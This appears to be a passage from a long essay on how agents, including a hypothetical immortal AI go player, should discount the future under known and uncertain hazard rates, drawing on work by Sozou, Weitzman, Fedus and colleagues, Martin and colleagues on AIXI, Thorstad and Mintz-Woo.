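Those who expect the risk to keep falling reply that technology can also remove threats. Cheap detection and sterilization could stop epidemics, and deflection could stop asteroids. Most local disasters would not reach settlements around other stars. AI systems that reliably do what people want, called aligned systems, could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for as long as the treaties were needed. Any single hostile system would then face a vast number of others that already controlled most of the available resources.

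The critics' assumption of a constant rate is hard to defend, because the risk probably has a trend. Technology, population and the number of people with access to weapons are all changing in particular directions, and the critics may be right that the risk is rising. They can fairly ignore ups and downs that average out, since only the total hazard matters. A rate that alternates between zero and 2% a year has almost the same effect over a century as a steady 1%.

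It is also hard to be confident that the risk will become negligible. A treaty that lasts a million years needs enforcers that stay reliable for a million years, and nobody has experience of either. An AI system that is aligned today might not be after many rounds of changes. But the case for optimism does not require certainty. A safe state with a risk of one in a million per century would last 100 million years on average, so even a modest chance of reaching it adds far more expected time than the critics' 8,400 years.

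One proposed compromise is to discount at today's risk and lower the rate when the world becomes safer. This would repeat the mistake of the agent that keeps changing its rate. If the risk halves every century, people a thousand years from now should have a weight of about 0.69, but this method would give them 0.16. Lowering the rate later would not fix decisions that nobody could undo, such as where to bury radioactive waste.

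An agent that does not age needs the same kind of forecast for whatever could destroy all its copies. Spreading the copies out gives little protection against flaws they all share, or against a hostile agent that follows them to other stars. The danger from these sources also has to keep falling for the total hazard to stay finite.

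## What to do when the hazard rate is unknown

The agents discussed so far knew their hazard rates, even when those rates were changing. A real agent has to estimate its hazard rate, and estimates can differ widely. For example, two estimates of how often the largest volcanic eruptions happen differ by a factor of about 65.

Suppose a machine faces a constant hazard but doesn't know whether it is 1% or 0.01% a year, and thinks the two equally likely. Discounting at the average rate, 0.505%, would be a mistake because it understates the machine's chance of survival. If 1,000 such machines were split evenly between dangerous and safe places, about 184 of those in dangerous places and 495 of those in safe places would remain after a century. The chance of lasting a century is 68%, while the average rate implies 60%. After a thousand years, about 452 machines would remain, all in safe places.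 The chance of lasting that long is 45%, while the average rate implies 0.6%.

The average hazard rate is wrong for later years because most of the machines that survive were in safe places from the start. These machines make up 73% of the survivors after a century and almost all of them after a millennium. A machine planning today should therefore use a discount rate of 0.505% a year for the near future, 0.28% for a century from now, and 0.01% for a millennium from now, even though no place becomes safer.

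### Sozou's curve

Sozou applied this reasoning to an agent that considers every possible hazard rate λ. The simplest version gives λ an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are the most likely and higher ones become steadily less so. The agent's chance of surviving to time t is the average of exp(−λt) over this distribution:

S(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)·exp(−λ/k)·exp(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

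The discount rate is therefore

k/(1 + kt)

If k is one in a million a year, the discount rate starts at one in a million and falls to half that after a million years and a tenth after nine million. Noisy forecasts can produce the same hyperbola, but here it comes from uncertainty about survival.

An agent may be more or less sure of its hazard than this. The *gamma distribution* allows for that with two numbers, α and β. Its mean is α/β, and it gives

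S(t) = (β/(β + t))^α, with a discount rate of α/(β + t)

Such an agent knows roughly as much as one that has watched for β years and seen α disasters. Each further year of survival adds one to β. Sozou's exponential case has α = 1 and β = 1/k. The next table shows how much weight four agents give the future when they all expect a hazard of one in a million a year but differ in confidence.

| Agent's knowledge | After 100,000 years | After 1 million | After 10 million | After 1 billion |
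|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of the rate | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | practically 0 |
| α = 4 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.007 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| α = 1 (Sozou's case) | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| α = 1/4 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

Uncertainty about the hazard rate hardly matters over the first 100,000 years, but over a billion years it matters more than anything else about the agent's situation. Almost all the weight on outcomes that distant comes from the possibility that the hazard rate is much lower than expected.

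Uncertainty about the hazard rate can even make the agent's expected lifespan infinite. The expected lifespan is β/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* proves that a steady reward has infinite value in the second case. An agent with Sozou's prior is sure to die eventually, but its expected lifespan is infinite because it gives enough credence to extremely low hazards, under which it would live for an extremely long time. A go player with this prior would always expect to gain from another lesson, and so would again study forever. Climate economics has a similar problem. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* shows that if the right discount rate for utility might be very close to zero, the expected harm from warming can grow without limit.

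Ageing works against this kind of learning. Halevy gives a person an unknown frailty, which sets the overall level of their hazard, and lets the hazard grow exponentially with age as in the Gompertz law. With an exponential prior, the person's estimate of their own hazard falls over time only if it starts above the rate at which ageing raises the hazard. For people that rate is about 8.8% a year, while the yearly risk of death at 30 is only about 0.13%, so the estimate rises with age. If an agent does not age, its estimate falls with every year it survives.

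### Why the lowest rate governs the far future

Weitzman (1998) reached a similar result about interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. He was writing about projects whose effects last for centuries, such as preventing climate change. A constant discount rate makes a disaster 400 years away much less important than one 300 years away, and he thought almost nobody really feels this way.

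Suppose the constant rate will turn out to be r₁, r₂ or some other value, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Weitzman's main point is that we should average the discount *factors*, not the rates:

A(t) = p₁·exp(−r₁t) + p₂·exp(−r₂t) + …

The discount rate that goes with A(t) is an average of the possible rates, in which rate j has a share of pⱼ·exp(−rⱼt)/A(t). If r₁ is the lowest rate, the share of any other rate relative to it is

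(pⱼ/p₁)·exp(−(rⱼ − r₁)t)

This shrinks towards zero, so the average falls towards r₁. When the rates are hazard rates, each share is the probability the agent would assign to that hazard rate after surviving to time t.

The lowest rate can take a long time to dominate. Suppose an agent gives a 99% chance to an annual hazard of one in 1,000 and a 1% chance to one in a million. The lower hazard takes about 4,600 years to account for half of the weight on the future. In year 10,000 the weight is 0.01, about 200 times what the average hazard rate would give, and by year 20,000 it has hardly fallen. The agent should care about those two dates almost equally, but only a hundredth as much about each as about today. If the lower hazard were exactly zero, the weight would never fall below 0.01.

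This argument requires the unknown hazard rate to persist. If the machine in the first example drew a new rate every year, with an even chance of 1% or 0.01%, the draws would average out and its discount rate would stay at about 0.5%. Its chance of lasting a thousand years would be 0.6%, rather than the 45% it has when the rate is fixed. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) uses two centuries of American interest rates to make the same point about money, that uncertainty lowers the rate for the distant future if high or low rates tend to persist. Weitzman expected his result to hold for centuries if rates returned to normal very slowly, but not for the millennia after that.

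### When an uncertain hazard causes changes of mind

Sozou's discount curve is not exponential, and Strotz showed that an agent with such a curve will change its plans if it restarts the curve at each new moment. Whether this happens depends on how the agent revises its estimate of the hazard rate as it survives.

Suppose the go player has an exponential prior with a mean hazard of 10% a year. An admirer offers him a choice between 10 units in year 10 and 13 units in year 15. He gives those years weights of 0.5 and 0.4, which makes the prizes worth 5 and 5.2, so he plans to wait for the larger one. Surviving to year 10 lowers his estimate of the hazard to 5%. The later prize is then worth 13 × 0.8, or 10.4, compared with 10 for the earlier one, so he still waits.

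Suppose that he ignores the fact that he has survived and returns each day to his original prior. In year 10 he gives a prize five years away a weight of 0.67. The 13 units are then worth 8.7 to him, so he takes the 10. He has abandoned a plan he valued at 5.2 units at the start for one he valued at 5.

Halevy's theorem about people who update their beliefs as they survive applies to the first player, whatever his prior. Halevy credits the economist Omar Azfar with an earlier version for a constant, unknown hazard. Azfar also noticed that Weitzman's framework does lead to inconsistent choices. The results differ because a person who survives for a century learns that the hazard was probably low, but not whether the right rate of pure time preference is zero or 5%. Someone unsure about that rate therefore starts their average discount curve again from the beginning every day.

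When one danger threatens both prizes, as death does, Sozou's agent should not grow more patient as the dates approach, because its plan already allows for what it will learn by surviving. In year five, the go player's two prizes are worth 7.5 and 7.8, the same ratio as at the start. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that the agent should grow more patient, because each day without disaster lowers its estimate of the danger. Their argument would hold if each prize faced its own danger, since the survival of both would be extra evidence.

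Their own explanation for changes of mind is uncertainty about *when* a reward will arrive. In their example, a blackbird is waiting for either raspberries, which should be ripe in five days, or blackberries, which are better but should take ten. Either crop might ripen early. Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and the blackberries 12.5, each crop has an 8% chance of ripening on any day before its due date, and crows arrive at a rate of 10% a day. At first the blackberries have an expected value of 7.2 and the raspberries 6.8. If nothing has ripened after four days, the blackberries' expected value is 8.7 and the raspberries' is 9.1, so the bird should switch if it still can. Much of the blackberries' initial value came from the chance that they would ripen early, and part of that chance has gone.

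This reversal is consistent, because the bird gains by it and would not want to prevent it. A problem arises when an animal that has evolved an urge to switch meets rewards that come at fixed times. In experiments that Dasgupta and Maskin describe, pigeons chose between a small early meal and a larger late one, and could change their choice before the first meal came. Pecking a third key removed the chance to change. Few pigeons pecked it at first, and those that came to use it regularly were mostly ones that had often chosen the larger meal and then switched to the smaller one.

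### Learning programs in worlds of unknown danger

In 2019 Fedus and colleagues built Sozou's idea into a learning program. In their tasks, a hazard is drawn at random at the start of each attempt and then stays fixed. If it is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean k, every way of behaving has the same value as it would in a safe world where the agent discounts a reward at time t by 1/(1 + kt).

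Programs that learn from rewards usually rely on a shortcut. They estimate the value of a situation as the next reward plus γ times the value of the situation that follows, which works only if every step of delay multiplies value by the same γ. Fedus and colleagues kept the shortcut by having one network learn many estimates at once, each with its own γ, and then adding them up. The sum works because

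∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1 + kt)

so a hyperbola is a mixture of exponential curves. In practice they approximated the integral with a limited number of curves.

They tested this in a simple task called Pathworld, where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path number i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i, and the agent may die at any step. With a mean hazard of 0.05 per step, a path of 100 steps with a reward of 10 is worth about 1.67. An agent with a fixed γ of 0.975 would value it at about 0.80, even though it would still pick the best path overall. Across all the paths, the hyperbolic agent's estimates had an average squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for every fixed γ tested.

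Much of this advantage came from telling the agent the true distribution of hazards. When it assumed a mean hazard half as large as the real one, its error rose to 0.814, higher than with the best fixed γ. When the real hazards came from a uniform distribution with the same mean, its error was 0.235, only slightly better than the 0.266 for an agent using γ = 0.975. An agent with a poor idea of the possible hazards may therefore gain little from averaging over them.

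Fedus and colleagues then added their method to Rainbow, a strong program for playing Atari games, and improved its results in 14 of 19 games. But a version that learned all the estimates and still chose its actions using a single γ did about as well. The benefit seems to have come from learning to predict rewards over several timescales, not from hyperbolic discounting.

Later work dealt with some of these limits. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* points out that the 2019 agent uses one fixed policy however long it has survived, and derives equations for a policy that changes with elapsed time. An agent with such a policy can take its survival so far into account instead of restarting from its prior. Ali (2023), in *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that hyperbolic discounting helped another type of learning program on game levels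 it had not seen in training. In related experiments, learning over many timescales was not enough by itself, and the discount curve the agent acted on mattered, unlike in the Atari tests. Ali also proposed having an agent estimate its hazard rate from survival data, which would let it return to a single exponential discount rate.

### How far survival is evidence of safety

An agent that learns from its survival will grow more confident of its safety the longer it lasts, even if it is in great danger. Martin and colleagues prove this for AIXI, whose probabilities can sum to less than one. They interpret the shortfall as a chance of death.

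A risky hypothesis might give one observation a 60% probability and another 35%, leaving a 5% chance that the agent dies. A safe version of it scales the same two figures up to about 63% and 37%, so that they sum to 100%. Whichever observation the agent receives was slightly more likely under the safe version, so each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis against the safe one by 0.95. Theorem 10 states that these odds can never rise. Only the agent's death could raise them, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

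If these are the only two hypotheses and they start out equally likely, the risky one has a probability of about 0.6% after 100 steps. The agent then puts its chance of dying at the next step at about one in 3,400, but if the risky hypothesis is true, the real chance is still one in 20. Theorem 11 extends this to all of AIXI's hypotheses. AIXI's estimated chance of death tends to zero along the path it actually follows, whatever the true chance.

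This can be reasonable. Only 0.6% of agents in the risky world last 100 steps, so if half of all agents start in each world, more than 99% of those still alive at that point are in the safe one, and they are right to feel safe. The result is worrying mainly because the starting odds may be wrong, and an agent that began too confident of its safety will never see evidence to correct it. The result also depends on the agent treating perfect safety as a real possibility. An agent that is certain the hazard is at least one in a hundred million will never estimate it to be lower. For AIXI, the proof of Theorem 11 relies on a prior that favours hypotheses a short program can express.

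The confidence covers only what the agent has done. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can either stay safely where it is or jump off a cliff and die. It always stays, so it never gains evidence about jumping and can go on believing that a jump would kill it. Similarly, a machine that has spent a thousand years in a bunker has learned very little about the dangers of leaving it.

An agent also learns slowly from its own survival when the hazard is low, because surviving t years is good evidence against annual hazards far above 1/t but almost none against hazards far below it. If the agent starts with an exponential prior whose mean is an annual hazard of one in a million, it lowers its estimate by only one part in 10,000 over its first century. If the prior mean is 10%, its estimate falls to 0.9% in the same time.

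An agent that remembers its starting point can count the years it has survived since then as evidence that the hazard rate is low. Someone might object that survival is no evidence, since no agent could find itself dead. But the go player who ignored his survival reasoned this way, and it made him break a plan that was in his interest. When he made the plan, he knew he was more likely to reach year 10 if the hazard was low, and he would want any later self to remember that.

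The objection is stronger for catastrophes that happened before the observer existed. People who search the Earth's past for an impact that wiped out their own ancestors will never find one, however common such impacts are. If impacts had sterilized 900 of 1,000 planets like ours, the people on the other 100 would all find no sterilizing impact in their past. Martin and colleagues mention this *observation selection effect* in connection with AIXI, and writers on catastrophic risk call the missing part of the record an *anthropic shadow*. Philosophers disagree about whether those people may treat their own existence as evidence that sterilizing impacts are rare. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues judged the bias to be small for their limit on the rate of natural extinction. An agent can avoid much of the dispute by using records that would exist whether or not anyone had survived.

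The Moon has such a record. It moves through the same region of space as the Earth, so the same population of asteroids and comets hits it, and it has no wind, rain or life to wear the craters away. An impact that ended all life on Earth would leave the Moon's older craters intact. Astronomers can count the craters on surfaces of known age and scale the result up to allow for the Earth's larger size and stronger gravity.

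A crater count fits easily into the gamma formula, because each recorded impact adds one to α and each year covered adds one to β. Suppose an agent starts with Sozou's prior and a mean hazard of one in a million. The lunar record then shows that three bodies large enough to destroy all its copies should have hit the Earth in the past billion years. Its estimate becomes

(1 + 3)/(1,000,000 + 1,000,000,000)

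or about one in 250 million a year. The agent would have to survive for about 250 million years to lower its estimate that far by survival alone. It is also much surer of the new figure, which would take another billion years of quiet to halve, so its discount curve will be close to an exponential for a very long time.

The Moon holds no record of most other dangers, such as nuclear wars or computer viruses. An agent can learn more about these from partial disasters. If it keeps copies of itself at many sites, it can count how often it loses one and how often the same cause destroys several. These counts have no survivorship bias as long as at least one copy was certain to survive to make them. No copy could record the loss of all of them at once, so the agent has to estimate how likely that is from how often smaller groups have been lost together.

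## When the agent can reduce the hazard itself

An agent that knows its dangers can often reduce them, for example by moving a backup, repairing a dam or paying for a telescope that looks for asteroids. Once its choices affect its chance of survival, a fixed discount rate no longer represents the danger properly, as Tyler and Perplexed both accepted.

Suppose the go player has a 5% yearly chance of death and takes no lessons, so the rest of his life is worth about 24,300 units. His designers left death out of his model of the world and built the 5% into his goals as a fixed discount rate. He still chooses correctly between prizes at different dates. But suppose a doctor offers a treatment that would lower his risk to 4% a year. It would raise the value of his remaining life to about 30,600 units, so he should be willing to pay up to about 6,200 for it. He will pay nothing, because he discounts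 at 5% with or without the treatment. He would also accept 100 units to play on a boat with a 1% chance of sinking, although the risk lowers his expected winnings by about 243 units.

### What a smaller hazard is worth

An agent with a rate of pure time preference ρ and a constant hazard h values a steady flow of utility u at

V = u/(ρ + h)

Lowering the hazard permanently by Δ raises this value by

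uΔ/((ρ + h)(ρ + h − Δ))

Suppose an agent's only danger is an asteroid impact, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, and the agent can permanently halve that chance. Doing so raises its expected lifespan from one million years to two million. If the agent values all times equally, it gains a million years' worth of utility. If it has a pure time preference of 5% a year, it gains only 0.0002 years' worth, or about an hour and three-quarters.

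Other dangers have the same effect as pure time preference. If the agent has no pure time preference but faces a one in 1,000 yearly chance of destruction by war, it will last about 1,000 years on average. Halving the impact hazard adds about half a year to its expected life. The formula gives the same answer whether the 0.1% is a pure time preference or a war hazard, because only the sum of the two matters.

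| Pure time preference plus other hazards, per year | Gain from halving the impact hazard |
|---|---|
| none | 1,000,000 years |
| 1 in a million | 170,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,300 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 months |
| 1% | 1.8 days |
| 5% | 1¾ hours |

Even a modest pure time preference therefore removes almost all of an agent's reason to guard against rare destruction. The table also shows that protection against one danger is worth little while much larger ones remain. The agent that faces both war and asteroids should start with war, since halving that hazard would gain it almost 1,000 years. If it eliminated the war hazard, protection from asteroids would be worth a million years again.

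These gains also depend on how long the protection lasts. Suppose the agent with no other dangers halves the impact hazard for only one century. Its chance of surviving that century rises by 0.00005, and survival gives it another million years on average, so it gains 50 years. If the hazard were ten times as high, the protection would raise its chance of survival ten times as much, but its future would be a tenth as long, so it would still gain about 50 years.

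### Thorstad's argument about pessimism

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) uses a similar cancellation to challenge people who think that human extinction is likely and conclude that preventing it is overwhelmingly important. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

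This is four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries' worth if it is 0.1%.

Suppose people can reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting later centuries. The gain is fv, where v is the value of one century, whatever the risk was. Halving a 20% risk saves the future in one case out of ten, but that future is worth only five centuries, counting the present one. Halving a 2% risk saves it in one case out of a hundred, and it is worth 50 centuries. Both gains are worth half a century. If people instead remove one percentage point of risk, they gain a twentieth of a century when the original risk is 20% and half a century when it is 2%.

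Lasting protection is worth more, but pessimism reduces its value too. If people cut the risk in every century by a fraction f, they gain

(f/(1 − f)) × (v/r)

A 90% cut in risk is worth 45 centuries if the original risk was 20%, and 4,500 centuries if it was 0.2%. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could keep such protection going for millions of years. An agent that does not age is better placed to do so because it can maintain its own defences. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to protection that lasts for different lengths of time and to risks that change.

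Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one doesn't help the pessimist's case either, because it raises the value of prevention far more for optimists. Suppose the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and almost 50,000 times if it is 0.2%.

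In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies the point about competing hazards to a published estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, and assumed that ten billion people would live on Earth for the next million years if no such catastrophe occurred. In one of their models, the cost was $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. When Thorstad includes the other ways humanity could die out, using a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000. His benchmark for the best health charities is about $100. With a total risk of only 1% per century and lasting protection, the cost is still $18 to $50, so most of the dispute is about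 the size of the other extinction risks.

### If the danger is temporary

The argument changes if people face a high risk only for a while. Thorstad models such a *time of perils* as N centuries with risk r, followed by a much lower risk for ever. If V is the value of the safe period to those who reach it, reducing this century's risk by a fraction f gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹V

The first part is less than one century of value, so any enormous gain has to come from the second part. The next table gives the gain, in centuries, from cutting this century's risk by 10% when r is 20%.

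| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long life if they survive it, should put a lot of effort into surviving. If the danger instead lasts all year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do today, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

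Whether pessimism strengthens or weakens the case for prevention also depends on how long the danger is expected to last. If it lasts only one century, the gain from cutting it by a given fraction is proportional to r, so a higher risk makes prevention more valuable. If it lasts N centuries, the second part of the formula grows with r until r reaches 1/N and then falls. That peak is at 50% for two centuries but only 2% for fifty.

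Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting the period of danger to be short are inconclusive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, argues that as societies grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they will spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come more from new technology than from consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. Equipment that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. For an agent with a one-in-a-million yearly impact hazard, a system that halves the hazard increases the total risk if its own yearly chance of causing an impact is above one in two million.

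The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replied that the hypothesis of a short danger does not have to be probable, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high on average. His arithmetic is consistent with the table. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and a 99% chance to a permanent risk of 20% per century. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 1.7 centuries, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. For the same reason, an agent unsure of its own hazard rate gives most weight to the lowest possible rates when it values the distant future.

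Thorstad (2025) replies in *Epistemics (Part 10)* that the 1% needs an argument. The hypothesis requires that risk is high now, falls by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 within a few centuries, and then stays almost at zero for a million years or more. Anyone can invent strong claims about the future, such as one in which a dictator named Carol tortures everybody, and most of these deserve a tiny probability. Yetter-Chappell responded that such inventions are far less credible than a time of perils, and that his 1% was only an illustration. Both points seem right. A credence of one in 100,000 would add only 0.0016 centuries in the example above, so the disagreement is about which credence the evidence supports.

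*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, challenges the idea of a constant hazard. Humanity may face the danger from superintelligent AI only once, and a benign system might then remove other dangers. Suppose this one-time danger has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Avoiding it is worth about 100 centuries if the later risk is 0.1% per century, but only 0.4 of a century if the later risk is 20%. A one-time danger therefore helps the case for prevention only if later dangers are small.

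In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues instead that even if humanity is certain to die out fairly soon, advanced technology might first create an immense amount of wellbeing. This could be true of humanity, but it does not help the go player. He can win only so many games in an hour, so he needs a long life to earn a large total.

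### Does a greater risk of extinction weaken the incentive to prevent it?

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, reach a similarly uncomfortable conclusion by asking how extinction affects impatience. In their model, humanity has a chance M of extinction in each period, and each person has a separate chance m of dying while humanity survives. A selfish person multiplies next period's utility by

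(1 − M)(1 − m)

and does not care which of the two risks kills them. Someone who cares equally about every member of a family line multiplies it by

(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b)

where b is the birth rate. If births exactly replace deaths, this is just 1 − M. Births protect the family from individual deaths in the way that new copies protect a machine from separate accidents. Extinction is the family's common-mode hazard.

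Suppose m is 1% a year and M is 0.1%. The selfish person discounts at about 1.1% a year and the stable family at 0.1%. If M rises to 1%, the selfish person's rate nearly doubles, to about 2%, and the family's rises tenfold, to about 1%. Growiec and Prettner also consider the interests of a gene, which a child has only about a 50% chance of inheriting. If births make up for only half the loss from deaths, the gene's rate is about 0.6% when M is 0.1%. In every version, the discount rate includes the full risk of extinction because extinction would leave nobody to have children.

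Paradoxically, people who learn of a greater danger become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. This is plausible for slow projects. If a defence system will take 50 years to build, its benefits have a weight of 0.95 when the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%, but only 0.61 when the risk is 1%.

However, the people in this model cannot change M. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for a measure that people believe will work, since they can approve it and lower their estimate of the danger at the same time. That exception covers much of what prevention is supposed to do. We can use the earlier formula to see what happens when an agent with pure time preference ρ is able to halve M immediately and for good. Its gain is

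uM/((2ρ + M)(ρ + M))

The value of halving the hazard M rises with M until M is about 1.4 times the rate of pure time preference, ρ. If ρ is 5% a year, for example, the value is greatest when the hazard is about 7% a year.

The gain does fall as M rises if ρ is zero, because the agent has less future to save. But it also expects to pay any yearly cost for fewer years. The largest share of its yearly utility that it should give up to halve the danger is

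(M/2)/(ρ + M)

which is always one-half when ρ is zero, and rises with M otherwise. So a greater danger doesn't make an agent less willing to pay a yearly price for halving that danger. What does make it less willing is a greater danger from something else, as in Thorstad's argument.

### Explicit probabilities or a discount rate

A decision can account for a possible catastrophe either by calculating over every outcome or by using a discount rate. According to Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, the philosopher John Broome would list every outcome, give each a probability and a value, and add up the results. This method makes it clear that the future counts for less because of risk, and it can handle any pattern of danger. Mintz-Woo agrees that a complete calculation would be ideal but thinks a discount rate is better for some outcomes.

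He sets two conditions. The event must lie outside the planner's model, and its probability must not depend on anything in that model. What follows the event must be equally good or bad whichever plan the planner chose.

Suppose the machine that looks after a forest can plant an oak that will be worth 10 units in 80 years or a beech that will be worth 8. There is a 10% chance that radiation from an exploding star will kill every tree on Earth before then. If X is the value of a world without trees, planting the oak has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1X and planting the beech has an expected value of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1X. The oak is better by 1.8 units whatever X is. Multiplying the value of each tree by 0.9 gives the same difference, so the machine can compare them without deciding what X is. Mintz-Woo considers this an advantage because people disagree about how to value extinction, and some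 think it has no definite value.

The event does not have to be bad. In a rough estimate for climate policy, he sets the rate at 0.1% a year for human extinction, then adds 0.01% for the chance that people leave the Earth and another 0.01% for the chance that they find a way to live on it unaffected by the climate. Any of these would make today's climate policy irrelevant to what happens afterwards.

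Parfit objected that discounting for risk misstates our moral view because it implies that later harms matter less, when they are only less likely. Mintz-Woo answers that a harm's lower present value does not indicate how much it will matter when it happens. His rate also avoids the problem of Giordano Bruno, because past events are no longer uncertain, so there is no reason to discount them for risk.

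His conditions rule out a discount rate when an agent can protect itself. If the agent is deciding whether to build an asteroid defence, the chance of an impact depends on its choice, so the first condition fails. If it is deciding whether to keep a backup on the Moon, its choice doesn't change the chance of an impact, but the second condition fails because an impact would end the agent only if it had no backup. Broome's method handles both decisions. An agent with a lot of power over its surroundings will need that method more often, since it can influence more of the dangers it faces.

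### Counting the same danger twice

Mintz-Woo warns that a discount rate must not cover dangers that the model already includes. The go player counts his risk of death twice if he has a built-in discount rate of 5% and also allows for his 5% chance of death.

Counting a hazard h twice reduces the value of safety even more than it reduces the value of the future. It halves the value of a steady flow u, from u/h to u/(2h), but it cuts the value of a very small reduction Δ in the hazard to a quarter, from uΔ/h² to uΔ/(2h)².

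The go player therefore values the rest of his life at about 12,200 units instead of 24,300, and the doctor's treatment at about 1,400 instead of 6,200. He would refuse the treatment if it meant giving up 2,000 units. He would also board the leaking boat for 150 units, because he thinks the risk reduces the value of his remaining life by only 122. The rate makes him more careless with his life, although his designers may have added it to make him take death seriously.

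Designers can fix this by leaving out the built-in discount rate and letting the agent model its own survival. If that is too complicated, they can use a rate only for dangers the agent cannot affect, such as vacuum decay, and have it model the rest explicitly. They would have to revise this division as the agent's abilities grew. Before anyone could find or deflect asteroids, a planner could safely include impacts in a discount rate. If an agent can do both, its designers have to take impacts out of the rate, or it will see no point in preventing them.

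## What happens when nothing is discounted

An agent with no built-in discount rate hardly discounts the future at all if engineers make it almost indestructible. The strongest technical argument for keeping a discount rate is that an agent with an endless future may have no best plan without one.

### The player who never stops studying

An immortal go player who does not discount the future never stops studying, because each week of lessons sets him back by a finite amount and benefits him forever. After 1,000 weeks, he loses only about one game in 58,000, and he would need about 79,000 years to make up for the time spent on the next lesson. He still takes it, because he has those years. Each lesson is better than stopping just before it, but taking all of them is the worst plan he could follow.

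Even a tiny risk of death prevents this. After n weeks of lessons, another week costs 170 − 96 × 0.99ⁿ units and raises his weekly earnings by 0.96 × 0.99ⁿ. If he expects to live L more years, or 52L weeks, the lesson pays when

0.96 × 0.99ⁿ × 52L ≥ 170 − 96 × 0.99ⁿ

For a long life, the best number of lessons is therefore about

99.5 ln L − 122

The amount of study worth doing grows only with the logarithm of his expected lifespan. Each lesson gains him about 1% less than the one before, so his life must be about 1% longer to justify one more lesson. Doubling his lifespan adds 69 weeks of study.

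| Expected lifespan | Weeks of lessons | Years of study | Share of an average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 years (5% yearly risk) | 183 | 3.5 | 18% |
| 1 million years | 1,253 | 24 | 0.002% |
| 1 billion years | about 1,940 | 37 | 0.000004% |
| a googol (10¹⁰⁰) years | about 22,800 | 438 | practically none |
| endless | no limit | no limit | all of it |

The share of his life he spends studying shrinks towards zero as his expected lifespan grows, but jumps to 100% when that lifespan is infinite. So a rule that works for every finite lifespan can fail for an infinite one.

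Economists have met the same problem when studying saving. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) describes a version by Kenneth Arrow. Only the first generation can invest, and each unit of income it gives up produces a small benefit for every later generation, for ever. If all generations count equally, the first should invest more whenever it has any income left. Arrow concluded, apparently with some reluctance, that later generations must count for less.

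### Dangers that leave the total infinite

Without discounting, an agent's expected total utility can be infinite even if the agent risks dying. A steady flow of utility has a finite expected total only if the agent's expected lifespan is finite, and some agents that face a real risk of death have an infinite expected lifespan.

The problem returns if an agent has any chance of surviving forever, which it can get by steadily adding copies of itself. Even a one-in-a-billion chance is enough, because a billionth of an infinite return is still infinite. Suppose the go player is almost sure that he has a 5% risk of dying each year, but gives a one-in-a-billion chance to being immortal. If he maximizes his expected total, he will study until he dies, probably within a few decades, without having played a game.

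The total can also be infinite when death is certain, as it is for Sozou's agent with the survival function 1/(1 + kt). Its expected time alive before year T is

ln(1 + kT)/k

If k is one in a million, the agent can expect to live for about 6.9 million of the next billion years. Each time that period is made ten times longer, the expected lifespan within it grows by another 2.3 million years, without limit.

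Chichilnisky and colleagues show that this can't happen if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and there are limits to how good or bad each life can be. A planner can then add up everyone's utility without any pure time preference, discounting only for the chance of extinction. The go player meets the equivalent condition if his expected lifespan is finite, since he can gain at most 120 units in any week. The problem can return if engineers protect him so well that his expected lifespan becomes infinite.

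### Average reward

Perplexed mentioned maximizing utility per hour, rather than total utility, as one alternative to discounting. This correctly favours fast play but, as he added, does not solve the problem of the lessons.

If the player has to take all his lessons before he starts playing, a longer course always gives a higher long-run average, so there is no best length. If he can go back to his teacher later, he can do better by taking lessons forever, but less and less often. The share of his time spent on lessons and the share of games he loses then both shrink toward zero, and his average approaches 120 units a week, the highest possible.

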